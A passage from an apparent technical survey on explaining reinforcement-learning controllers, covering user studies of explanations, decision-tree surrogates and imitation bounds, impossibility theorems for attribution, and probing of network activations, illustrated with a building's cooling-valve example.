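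The number of changed features is a bigger problem. Even the best method changed about 12 features on average, and a person who is told that changing all 12 would have led to a different action does not know which of them mattered. The study also accepted any change of action, so moving seven bikes instead of eight would count, although an operator would hardly regard that as a different decision. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test the explanations on users.

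### Liking an explanation and predicting the controller

Many studies that involve users ask for their opinions. *CausalXRL* (2026), which explains agents with cause-and-effect diagrams, reports that users gave its diagrams of single situations average ratings of 4.63 for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for seeming reliable, presumably out of 5. All the average ratings it reports could have come from only eight people. A harder test is whether people who have seen an explanation can predict what the controller will do.

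Early results on that test were discouraging. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) asked people to predict the moves of an agent playing Pacman. People who saw saliency maps of the objects on the screen were right 58.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those who saw only screenshots. The difference was not statistically significant.

Anderson and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 124 people who had not studied computer science. Their agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants of the map. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars for the six parts of the value estimate, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which quadrant the agent would attack, then saw its action and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in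 writing how the agent made decisions.

The group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. Participants who saw the bars, with or without saliency maps, also did better than those who did not. The benefit of the maps was smaller and not quite significant. Some of the improvement may come from the tutorial, which described the bars as the agent's predictions of its future score. Participants then earned points if their descriptions mentioned that the agent tries to maximise its score.

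Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. On three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants were overwhelmed. People in the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. But explanations helped some people predict a decision that 77% of participants got wrong, in which the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of a tank that threatened a friend. About two thirds of the 19 people who predicted it correctly had seen the bars.

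Scoring predictions only as right or wrong might hide a benefit, because predicting the agent's second choice counts no more than predicting its last. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, therefore rescored these predictions with partial credit, based on how the agent ranked and valued the four options. They still found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.59 for ranks and 0.87 for values). With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit.

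They also ran a new study in which 86 people predicted an agent's moves in a game like noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares. Only 10 people got the first prediction exactly right, 3 got the second and 3 got the third, while about nine in ten got the fourth. When nearly everyone gets a question wrong or right, it is hard to tell whether an explanation helped. With partial credit, the only significant difference was on the first prediction, where people who saw one particular pair of explanations did worse than the others. Because there were several tests, this result could be due to chance.

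Reward decomposition has done better when the question was about the agent's priorities. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* added reward-decomposition bars to selected scenes from the agent's play and found that they substantially improved people's understanding. An earlier study had added saliency maps to such scenes and found little benefit. This makes sense because the bars show the agent's preferences directly.

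*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested whether 100 people recruited online could identify an agent's goal from different kinds of explanation. With dataset similarity explanations, they were right 53.0% of the time. With SARFA, a saliency method, they consistently mistook one goal for another. Another kind of explanation displayed the rewards the agent expected. People could recognise an agent that was trying to lose a life just from whether those rewards were positive or negative, without understanding how it chose its moves.

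The clearest recent evidence of better prediction comes from *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which presents a method for explaining teams of agents that carry out tasks together. For questions about why a task had not happened, participants saw a map of the failure and an explanation of the unmet conditions, then used a second map to predict what would happen in a new situation. Each participant used both this method and an existing one, in varying order, and the study counted correct predictions separately from ratings. People predicted better with the new method, probably because it distinguished what was certain to happen from what was only possible and accounted for how the agents depended on one another. But the study compared two explanations, so it does not show how much either would improve on watching the agents without one. Participants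 also predicted whether whole tasks would happen, which is much closer to asking whether the building will be cool by evening than to asking why the valve stood at 60%.

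## Simpler models in place of the controller

Saliency maps, Shapley values and counterfactuals describe how a network responds to particular readings. The building manager might prefer a page of rules that covers every reading. To get one, engineers can train a second, simpler model to imitate the network. They often use a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as "Is the water more than half a degree too warm?" Each answer leads to another question or to an action. The questions and actions are the tree's nodes, and the actions are also called leaves.

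### Explaining the network or replacing it

The manager could leave the network controlling the valve and use the tree as a surrogate, to learn why the network acts as it does. The tree would then have to match the network, because its explanation is false wherever the two differ. She could also switch the network off and use the tree to control the valve. As a replacement, the tree would only have to control the water effectively, and its explanation of each action would be exact because its tests would determine the valve's position.

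Saulières lists 34 works that fit a readable surrogate model to an existing policy and 54 that train a readable policy directly.

A decision tree that imitates a controller too poorly to explain it can still work well in its place. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid with 14 substations by choosing among 219 ways to switch its connections (*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*). They then fitted a tree with 199 nodes to the network's choices. In 100 test episodes of up to three weeks, the tree kept the grid running to the end 59 times and the network 37 times.

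But the tree chose the network's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states. The researchers also shuffled the inputs to see which ones mattered, and found that the network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mainly on which parts of the grid were connected. This kind of test can mislead when inputs are correlated, as these probably are. An engineer who read the tree to find out why the network had switched a line could easily get the wrong reason.

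The network was also fairly easy to beat. Dmitruka and Freivalds note that it was only partly trained and chose its actions partly at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The network mostly chose two of the 219 actions, so a small tree could cover most of its choices. In one episode the tree briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit.

### Extracting a decision tree

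Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely used extraction method called VIPER. It needs a trained network and value estimates for its actions, and works as follows:

1. Let the network run the plant, usually in a simulator, and record each state with the network's action.
2. Give each state s the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), which is the difference in value between following the network and taking the worst available action.
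3. Draw a training set from the record in proportion to these weights, and fit a tree to it.
4. Let the tree run the plant. In each state it reaches, record what the network would have done, and add this to the record.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the best tree.

Suppose the best valve position has a value of 10 and the worst 9.5 when the water is near its target, but 10 and −40 when a pipe is about to freeze. The weights are the differences, 0.5 and 50, so each recorded state of the second kind is 100 times as likely to enter the training set. The tree's questions are therefore concentrated on states where a wrong valve position would do more harm.

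The weights can make the tree much smaller. For the video game Pong, described by seven numbers instead of a picture, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes and a perfect score. DAgger, an earlier method without the weights, needed 7,967 nodes. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a moving cart, but a simulated running robot took 9,757 and still earned about 4% less reward than the network. A smaller tree might work even where VIPER produces a large one, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

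VIPER can also introduce faults. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test games, but an automated proof tool then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The network did not fail in that case, although Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other failures. Using the tree as a surrogate to explain the network would therefore have been misleading, because the tree had a fault that the network did not. The tree was still easy to repair for use as a replacement. The researchers found where it went wrong and added one question at the top, and the tool then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

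### Why agreement on recorded data misleads

If a tree agrees with the valve network on 99% of a month's recorded readings, and the controller acts 100 times a second, the two would differ about once a second on average. One different command hardly affects the water, but the differences are unlikely to be spread evenly. A tree gives the same wrong answer whenever the readings fall within the same range, so it might hold the valve too far closed for a whole minute. The water would then reach a temperature that the network had never allowed. The log has no readings at that temperature, so the 99% figure can't be used to predict what the tree will do next.

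Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give limits on the damage. Let T be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. In plain imitation, the tree learns only from states that the network visited. If it chooses a different action in a fraction ε of those states, then

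J(tree) ≤ J(network) + T²ε.

The tree can make a mistake at any of T steps, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. This is the worst case, but in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T. For one minute of valve commands, T is 6,000. With ε = 0.01, the limit on the extra cost is 360,000, which is useless because the total cost cannot exceed 6,000. The extra cost is guaranteed to be at most 60 only if the tree differs from the network in no more than one state in 600,000.

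DAgger improves on this by collecting data iteratively, as in step 4 of VIPER. The tree acts, and the network supplies the right answer in the states the tree reaches. If ε is the rate of disagreement in those states, then

J(tree) ≤ J(network) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. If the network can correct any valve error at a cost of at most 3, the extra cost is at most 3 × 6,000 × 0.01 = 180. But a pole that has fallen over stays down. In such a system u can be as large as T, and the limit is T²ε again.

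This second limit holds for any imitator, including a decision tree, once someone has measured ε in the states the imitator visits. DAgger also guarantees that repeated training will find a good imitator, but this guarantee relies on a mathematical condition that decision trees do not meet, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge. An engineer therefore has to put the finished tree in control in a simulator and count how often it disagrees with the original controller.

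Counting the steps where an imitator matches the network can rank two imitators in the wrong order. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, the network walks left along a corridor and turns down just before the end to collect a reward. An imitator that always walks left matches every step except the turn, but gets no reward. One that always walks right disagrees with the network at almost every step, but finds a reward nearly as large at the other end.

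### Fuzzy rules for part of a trajectory

*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, June 2026) makes behaviour in the loop part of the surrogate's training. The surrogate is a set of rules such as "if the pendulum's speed is positive and its angle is neutral, then push with this force". The rules are fuzzy, so a speed can be partly "neutral" and partly "positive". The surrogate's output is the average of all the rules' outputs, weighted by how well each rule applies.

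The first test used a pendulum balanced on a cart, with surrogates trained for 50 starting states. It measured two errors: the difference between the surrogate's commands and the controller's, and the difference between the pendulum's movements under each.

| Training of the surrogate | Error in commands | Error in the pendulum's angle |
|---|---|---|
| On the whole range of states | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
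| Near the starting state only | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| Then with data from the whole range added | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| Then adjusted to match the movement | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

Training the surrogate near the starting state made its commands about 20 times more accurate but did not improve the pendulum's movement, because the pendulum soon left the region the surrogate had learned. Adding data from the whole range made the commands slightly less accurate but the movement seven times more accurate. The experiment shows that a surrogate can match the controller's single commands more closely without matching its behavior in the loop any better. But it was an easy test for fuzzy rules, because the controller had only two inputs and was itself made of fuzzy rules.

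In the second, harder test, a neural network steered a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot, past three obstacles. Yin and colleagues replaced its 14 inputs with five quantities that people can interpret, such as the direction of the nearest obstacle. On four maps, their surrogates accounted for 74% to 80% of the variation in how sharply the robot turned. LIME, a common method that fits a simple linear formula around one state, accounted for 24% to 29%.

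The surrogate predicts only how sharply the robot turns, not whether it turns left or right, so it could not have driven the robot. None of the three measures reported for this task tests behaviour in the control loop. To explain a particular trip, the researchers fitted rules to the part in which the robot avoided an obstacle. According to the rules, the robot turned more sharply when the obstacle was straight ahead, and the distance to the obstacle mattered little.

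The interface is a language model that decides whether a request concerns one state, a region or the controller's general behaviour, and later turns the rules into prose. In a test with 1,000 generated requests, five small models made the right decision 94.5% to 100% of the time. This test did not check whether the prose is accurate. In the pendulum example, GPT-5.2 wrote that the controller pushes to bring the pendulum upright. That is probably true, but the rules only link speeds and angles to forces and do not state an aim. The "user" in these tests was an imaginary engineer, so the tests also do not show whether the explanations help real people.

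### How small a readable policy can be

Recent attempts to write policies as decision trees have had mixed results. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) is the closest to the manager's cooling plant. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) extracted trees with a maximum size of 1,024 for six standard test problems. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees for simulated teams of five to seven drones.

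| Task | Readable policy | Comparison with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | Tree with 3 to 31 questions | Reward close to the network's, given enough questions |
| Balancing a pole | Tree, maximum size 1,024 | Reward 488 against 500 |
| Landing a spacecraft | Tree, maximum size 1,024 | Reward 233 against 149 |
| Running robot | Tree, maximum size 1,024 | Reward 5,023 against 8,898 |
| Drone team | About 1,800 to 4,200 questions per drone | Same action in 97.9% of states |

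The running robot lost 44% of its reward, and whether this counts as failure depends on the standard. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. For the running robot, they found fairly readable policies that passed a threshold of 3,000, far below the 8,898 that the network in the table earned. They had relaxed some standard thresholds that they found too strict. For Seaquest, a video game they described with 180 numbers, none of the small policies reached the threshold. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be.

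A tree is also only as readable as its inputs. The drone trees matched the network in only 78.2% of cases when they used the drones' 14 raw readings. Farooq and Iqbal raised this to 97.9% by designing 50 candidate inputs by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target. A cooling plant has an advantage here because its sensors already measure quantities that people have names for.

Programs and formulas involve the same trade-off. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) writes scheduling policies as short programs. Deeper programs can perform better, but the paper limits the depth to four because people find large programs hard to understand. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) compresses a network that offsets the risk of financial options into a standard pricing formula plus a correction with three inputs. The formula often kept the network's advantage over the standard method, but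 was not better than the network on every measure. *DiPRL* (2026), another method for learning policies as programs, leaves to future work the question of whether people find such programs easier to understand.

### Should high-stakes controllers be readable from the start?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that designers of high-stakes systems should use readable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She reasoned that a surrogate model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, the original would be unnecessary. She also disputes the common belief that readable models perform worse, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities. She later co-wrote a proof that small decision trees can solve a class of mazes optimally.

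The results for the power grid and the heat pump support her view, and the running robot is a counterexample. However, a poor result from an extracted tree is weak evidence against her view, because extraction starts from a network that was not designed to be easy to imitate. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the extracted policy performs poorly when the tree cannot approximate the network well. A tree trained directly on the task might do better.

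Kohler and colleagues also question whether the trees in the maze proof are readable, since being a tree does not guarantee it. They cite Zachary Lipton's argument that a person may find a very deep tree harder to read than a compact network. In their tests, they rewrote policies as plain step-by-step code and measured the code's length and the time a computer took to produce one action. Trees were faster than networks, but some networks had shorter code than trees with a similar number of parameters. They used these measures as proxies for readability and did not test human readers.

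The objection is stronger for a whole policy than for a single decision. The larger drone trees have about 4,200 questions but are only 20 levels deep, so any one action depends on at most 20 answers. An investigator could read those answers after a collision, while an ordinary network uses nearly all its weights for every action. But nobody could keep 4,200 questions in mind and predict what the drone will do. Even for a single action, the answers don't explain why the thresholds were set where they are, and a slightly different input might have led down another branch.

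### Readable substitutes for deep search

None of these readable policies replaces a deep search. AlphaZero's network can choose moves without the search, but it plays much worse that way. A decision tree small enough for a person to read would probably play even worse.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) gives an encouraging example. Storm, a program that analyses Markov decision processes, computed a policy for a game about picking fruit. The first decision tree for this policy had 15 layers and was of little use to a reader, because Storm had made arbitrary choices that were hard to compress and the tree lacked the right tests. Researchers then added a test for which type of fruit was the most plentiful, and searched for a policy that would fit in a small tree. Within a minute they found one, which picks whichever type has the most fruit left.

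A readable policy can therefore exist even when the first one a computer finds is unreadable. But someone had to supply the idea of "most fruit left", and nobody has yet found such an idea for the longest chess endgames.

The planner's code might fit on a few readable pages, but reading it would not explain its decisions, because each one would still depend on 100,000 simulations and a learned value estimate. The manager could instead replace the planner with a short rule, such as "use setting 8 if a crowd is due within two hours and the building is above 22 degrees". The rule might work nearly as well on most days, but it would miss the unusual schedules that only a search finds. She could estimate how much those schedules are worth by running both the rule and the planner in a simulator.

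## Mathematical limits on post-hoc explanation

If the building manager keeps the network, she still needs explanations of what it does. Many of the methods tried so far misled people. Better methods may mislead people less, but several theorems show that any method with certain properties must sometimes fail. Whether a theorem matters for a particular controller depends on the theorem's assumptions.

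### What an attribution can hide

When the water is 1 degree too cold and the pump pressure has just risen by 0.3 bar, the two-input valve network opens the valve to 39%, compared with 48% when both inputs are at their normal value of zero. The Shapley value of temperature is −9 and that of pressure is 0, although the valve would close by another percentage point if the pressure had risen by 0.1 bar more. Pressure gets a value of 0 because it adds 3 percentage points when the temperature is unknown and removes 3 when it is known, and the Shapley value averages the two. The manager may therefore wrongly conclude that pressure doesn't matter here.

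Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a whole family of methods has this weakness. Let φⱼ be the attribution of input j and x the present reading. The baseline is the reading, or collection of readings, with which the method compares x. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. In the example, −9 + 0 = 39 − 48.
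- A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, it gives input j the same attribution as if fⱼ were the whole controller.

SHAP, the most common way to compute Shapley values for a model, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's slopes along a line from the baseline to x.

Three single-input controllers show why these properties cause problems. Each opens the valve to 50% at the baseline, where the water is on target, and to 60% at the present reading, where the water is 1 degree too warm.

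| Controller | From 0 to 0.5 degrees too warm | Above 0.5 degrees | Attribution at 1 degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opens from 50% to 55% | Keeps opening, by 10 points per degree | 10 |
| B | Opens from 50% to 70% | Closes, by 20 points per degree | 10 |
| C | Opens from 50% to 60% | Stays at 60% | 10 |

With only one input, completeness forces the attribution to be 60 − 50 = 10. The manager cannot use it to predict what happens if the water gets slightly warmer, because A, B and C all have this attribution, yet A would open the valve, B would close it and C would leave it alone. Linearity extends the argument to more inputs, since a network may treat each input separately. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near x and any number φ, some network has both that behaviour and attribution φ. The network only needs suitable outputs at readings farther from x, which affect the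 average over the baseline but not the behaviour the manager asked about.

The formal theorem is about telling two behaviours apart, such as "warmer water opens the valve" and "warmer water closes it". The manager may use any rule that turns attributions into a verdict. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all networks with the first behaviour, that she accepts that behaviour. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all networks with the second, that she rejects the first. The theorem states that

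specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the attributions alone can guarantee more than guessing does.

The theorem assumes that the inputs vary continuously near x and that the baseline includes readings outside the range the question is about. It also assumes that the possible networks are varied enough to combine any behaviour near x with linear pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large networks built from max(0, …) units meet this condition, but linear controllers do not.

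The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every network in the class, so it leaves open how attributions perform on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each attribution method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether small changes to an input would affect the output much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the output at x) sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

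The gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Where it exists, it correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes, but it can be wrong about larger ones. Completeness ties an attribution's scores to a total that the manager didn't ask about, so it is not enough reason to trust them. People have drawn consequential conclusions from such scores. For example, a study of clinical trials quoted by Bilodeau and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

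### Two thermometers on one pipe

Attributions can also change when an engineer retrains a controller, even if its behaviour stays the same. Plants often have redundant sensors in case one fails. Suppose two thermometers on the same pipe measure how many degrees the water is above its target temperature. Their readings, x₁ and x₂, always agree while both thermometers work. Training could produce any of three rules for adjusting the valve.

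| Rule | Both read 1.5 | Sensor 1 stuck at 0, sensor 2 reads 1.5 | More important sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 1.5 | Neither |
| 2x₁ | 3 | 0 | Sensor 1 |
| 2x₂ | 3 | 3 | Sensor 2 |

As long as the sensors agree, the three rules give identical commands, so neither logs of normal operation nor the training data can distinguish them. The rule the system learns may therefore depend on the random numbers used in training.

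Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of inputs by importance. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts input j above input k whenever the model's importance score for j is larger.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues.)

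The theorem assumes that for any two inputs in a correlated group, the first scores higher in one possible model and the second scores higher in another. The rules 2x₁ and 2x₂ satisfy this assumption, whereas x₁ + x₂ would only produce a tie. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking must put one sensor first, say sensor 1. If the ranking is stable, it must also put sensor 1 first for 2x₂. But a ranking faithful to 2x₂ puts sensor 2 first, which is a contradiction.

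The proof depends little on completeness, because even without it, a ranking faithful to both 2x₁ and 2x₂ would have to put each sensor above the other. Caraker and colleagues present the theorem as a choice of any two properties out of three, but under their definition of faithfulness, leaving the sensors unranked is not faithful to either rule. Leaving them unranked solves the problem only if "faithful" means never stating an order that the model contradicts.

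The proposed remedy is to train many models and average their importance scores, so that interchangeable inputs receive roughly equal scores. In tests on artificial data, two rankings of a correlated pair disagreed 16% to 19% of the time with single models and 3% to 4% of the time with averages over 25 models. Averaging suits an engineer who wants to know which measurements are generally useful for controlling the water, but an investigator needs to know about the one controller that was running. If that controller used 2x₁ and sensor 1 stuck at zero, the valve did not respond to the warm water, and an average that gives both sensors equal credit would hide the reason.

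That investigator should give up stability. She can examine the deployed network and truthfully report that it ignored sensor 2, as long as she does not assume that yesterday's version did too. This matters for controllers like the one Luo and colleagues retrained every day, because a report that ranks the inputs could change from Monday to Tuesday with no change in how the plant runs.

The work is a preprint by three independent researchers. Caraker and colleagues report that they checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. They say the main theorem assumes only the opposite scores, while the whole collection rests on 16 axioms. Such a check can show that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real models.

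The main theorem is short enough to verify by hand, but the preprint's other claims call for more caution. It reports that 68% of 77 public datasets produced unstable rankings, but two of its tables, apparently for the same setting, give disagreement rates of 48% and 0%. It also credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, although SHAP satisfies both.

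### The smallest set of inputs that settles a decision

An explanation does not have to score every input. Suppose a network uses yes-or-no inputs to decide whether to shut down a chiller. It shuts the chiller down if there is a leak, or if the pump is off and the water is close to freezing. All three conditions now hold. The manager would be satisfied with "it shut down because of the leak, and nothing else could have changed that".

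*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to find such answers. A set S of inputs is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S. Here the leak alone is a sufficient reason. The pump and the cold water together are another, but the leak is the smaller reason and so more informative.

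The obvious method is to test every set of inputs. With 40 binary inputs, testing one set of 10 means running the network on all 2³⁰ settings of the other 30, which takes about 30 hours at 0.1 milliseconds per run. There are about 848 million sets of 10. Faster methods exist for some kinds of model, as these results show.

| Question | Linear rule with a threshold | Decision tree | Neural network |
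|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of inputs sufficient? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k inputs? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k inputs alter the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |

A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works for every response?" Here the choice is the set S, and the responses are the settings of all the other inputs. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than both NP and coNP, and that none of the complete problems in the table has a fast method.

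The proofs use the fact that networks can compute logical formulas. For inputs a and b that are 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − a) computes "not a" and max(0, a + b − 1) computes "a and b". Any logical formula can therefore be turned into a network of similar size. The formula is true for every setting of its variables exactly when the empty set is a sufficient reason for the network to output "yes". A fast method for explaining networks would thus solve famously hard problems in logic. Barceló and colleagues note that a few layers are enough for this, so keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty.

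The last row of the table, on counterfactual explanations, shows one reason why methods that search for the smallest change may be slow or return a larger one. The tree column shows a limit to the advantage of readable models. The answers along one path of a tree always give a sufficient reason, but finding the smallest such reason may still be hard.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) considers sets of inputs that are sufficient to determine the output in every situation, not just the present one. A single situation in which a set does not determine the output rules it out. For a single-layer network, one of the paper's proofs connects this test to a standard hard problem, deciding whether some of the weights add up to a given target. Checking a set can therefore be fast for one decision but hard for the controller as a whole.

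These are worst-case results, which Barceló and colleagues list as a limitation. If the usual beliefs about complexity are right, no fast method works for all networks, but a particular chiller's network may be easy. The manager could also accept a reason that is irreducible but not the smallest. A program can find one by starting with all the inputs and removing each in turn, putting it back if the rest are not sufficient. This needs only one check per input, although each check may be slow. If the program tried removing the leak first, it would end with the pump and the cold water, which is a true reason but not the shortest.

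The definition fits some control decisions badly. It covers every setting of the remaining inputs, including combinations that the plant cannot produce, so a sufficient reason may have to include inputs that make no difference in practice. Also, because a valve position is a number, the manager would have to ask about a range, with something like "what guarantees that the valve is more than half open?"

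### Shorter explanations and where they err

With surrogates, the question is how short an explanation can be if it has to match the controller. In the terms of *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025), the controller is a function f, and an explanation is a simpler function g that approximates it. Rao measures the length of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity K(g), the number of bits in the shortest program that computes g. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant.

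By the theorem, if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the language, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. This follows because, if g matched f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). The theorem is close to a restatement of the definition of K, and it puts Rudin's argument about surrogates in formal terms.

The theorem's conclusion, that a much simpler explanation must be wrong on at least one input, is weak. A controller might follow the rule "open by 8 points per degree" except at one exact combination of 31 readings, where it closes the valve. Describing that combination might take several hundred bits, so the one-line rule is much simpler than the controller and must be wrong somewhere. But that combination may never occur, so the manager loses almost nothing by relying on the rule. The theorem would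 hold equally well if the explanation were wrong on half of all afternoons.

No one can use the theorem to prove that a particular controller has no short explanation, because no program can compute K in general. The weights of the drone Swift's policy take up about 670,000 bits at 32 bits each. This is roughly an upper limit on the policy's complexity, which could be much lower because a large network may have learned something that fits on one line.

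Rao also argues that the length of an explanation must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Rao divides the range of each input into intervals and lists one output for each resulting box. With 10 intervals per input, Swift's 31 inputs would give 10³¹ boxes. This shows that such a list is long enough, but it doesn't rule out a shorter explanation. A linear rule with 31 inputs, for example, needs only 31 gains and a constant. As stated, Rao's matching lower limit cannot hold for every smooth controller, because a controller that always gives the same output can be explained exactly in one line.

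Large errors are unavoidable if the controller follows no pattern. Suppose a separate coin toss decided whether a valve should be open or shut for each of the 2²⁰ combinations of 20 yes-or-no inputs. Rao claims that almost any explanation shorter than the full table would be wrong for at least a quarter of the combinations. This is too strong, since an explanation could list 60% of the table, guess the rest and be wrong for only about 20% of the combinations.

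The counting argument behind the claim does work for shorter explanations. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ explanations of at most k bits, and each has a probability of at most e^(−N/8) of matching three quarters of a random table. If k is below about 0.18N (189,000 bits here), almost certainly none of them does. But a valve controlled by a random table would be useless. Working controllers usually respond to similar readings in similar ways, which is the kind of pattern a short explanation can describe.

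### Asking a precise question

None of these theorems rules out explanation in general. A linear controller avoids most of the difficulties, because its attributions reveal its gains, a program can quickly find its smallest sufficient reasons, and its table of gains may be short enough to read. It still has the problem of the two thermometers, since x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ are both linear.

For other controllers, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a precise question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. The manager could ask whether, at the moment when pressure had a Shapley value of zero, the opening could have differed by 2 points or more if the pressure change had been up to 0.5 bar larger and the temperature had stayed the same. She can work out from the weights that the opening never changes by more than 20 points per bar. She divides the half bar into five equal intervals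 and runs the network at the middle of each.

| Pressure change (bar) | 0.30 (actual) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve opening (%) | 39 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 39.5 | 40.5 | 41.5 |

The answer is yes, because the last opening differs from the actual one by 2.5 points. Every pressure in the range is within 0.05 bar of one she tested, so the opening there is within 1 point of one she has seen. If all five openings had been less than 1 point from 39%, no pressure in the range could have moved the valve by 2 points, and a "no" would have been just as reliable. The five runs take half a millisecond and also show that the valve first closes and then opens, which a single score could not show.

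The guarantee depends on the limit of 20 points per bar. For a large network, the limit that engineers can prove is often far above the actual steepest slope, and the number of runs needed rises in proportion to the proven limit. The number of runs rises much faster with the number of inputs that vary together. Five values for each of ten inputs give almost ten million combinations, which take 16 minutes to compute.

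Random sampling can reduce the work if the manager accepts a small chance of missing an effect. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a network whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, with ten inputs that each change by 5%. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a change of more than 1% in the output at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. At 0.1 milliseconds per run, this takes two seconds, which an investigator can spare.

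She still has to choose the right test. If she varies the water temperature but always gives both thermometers the same reading, the rules 2x₁ and 2x₂ will produce identical answers, however many tests she runs. To find out which sensor the valve depends on, she has to give the thermometers different readings.

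## Reading the network's internal representations

Rerunning a network on chosen inputs shows how its output changes, but not how the network computes that output. An investigator who has the weights can also examine the activations, the numbers that the network's units produce while computing an output. She looks in them for quantities that a person would recognise, such as a water temperature, and for the steps that use those quantities.

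### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a known quantity from a network's activations. For activations h₁, h₂, … it computes

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

Training the probe adjusts its weights w and constant b but does not change the network. In the two-unit valve network, (h₁ − h₂)/5 equals the water's temperature minus its target whenever both units are above zero. Training a probe on such readings would produce this formula, so the investigator could say the network represents the water's temperature when it is near the target.

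She could not yet say that the valve depends on it. Suppose the network had a third unit, h₃, that copied the outdoor temperature but had a weight of zero in the formula for the opening. A probe would read the outdoor temperature perfectly, although it never affects the valve.

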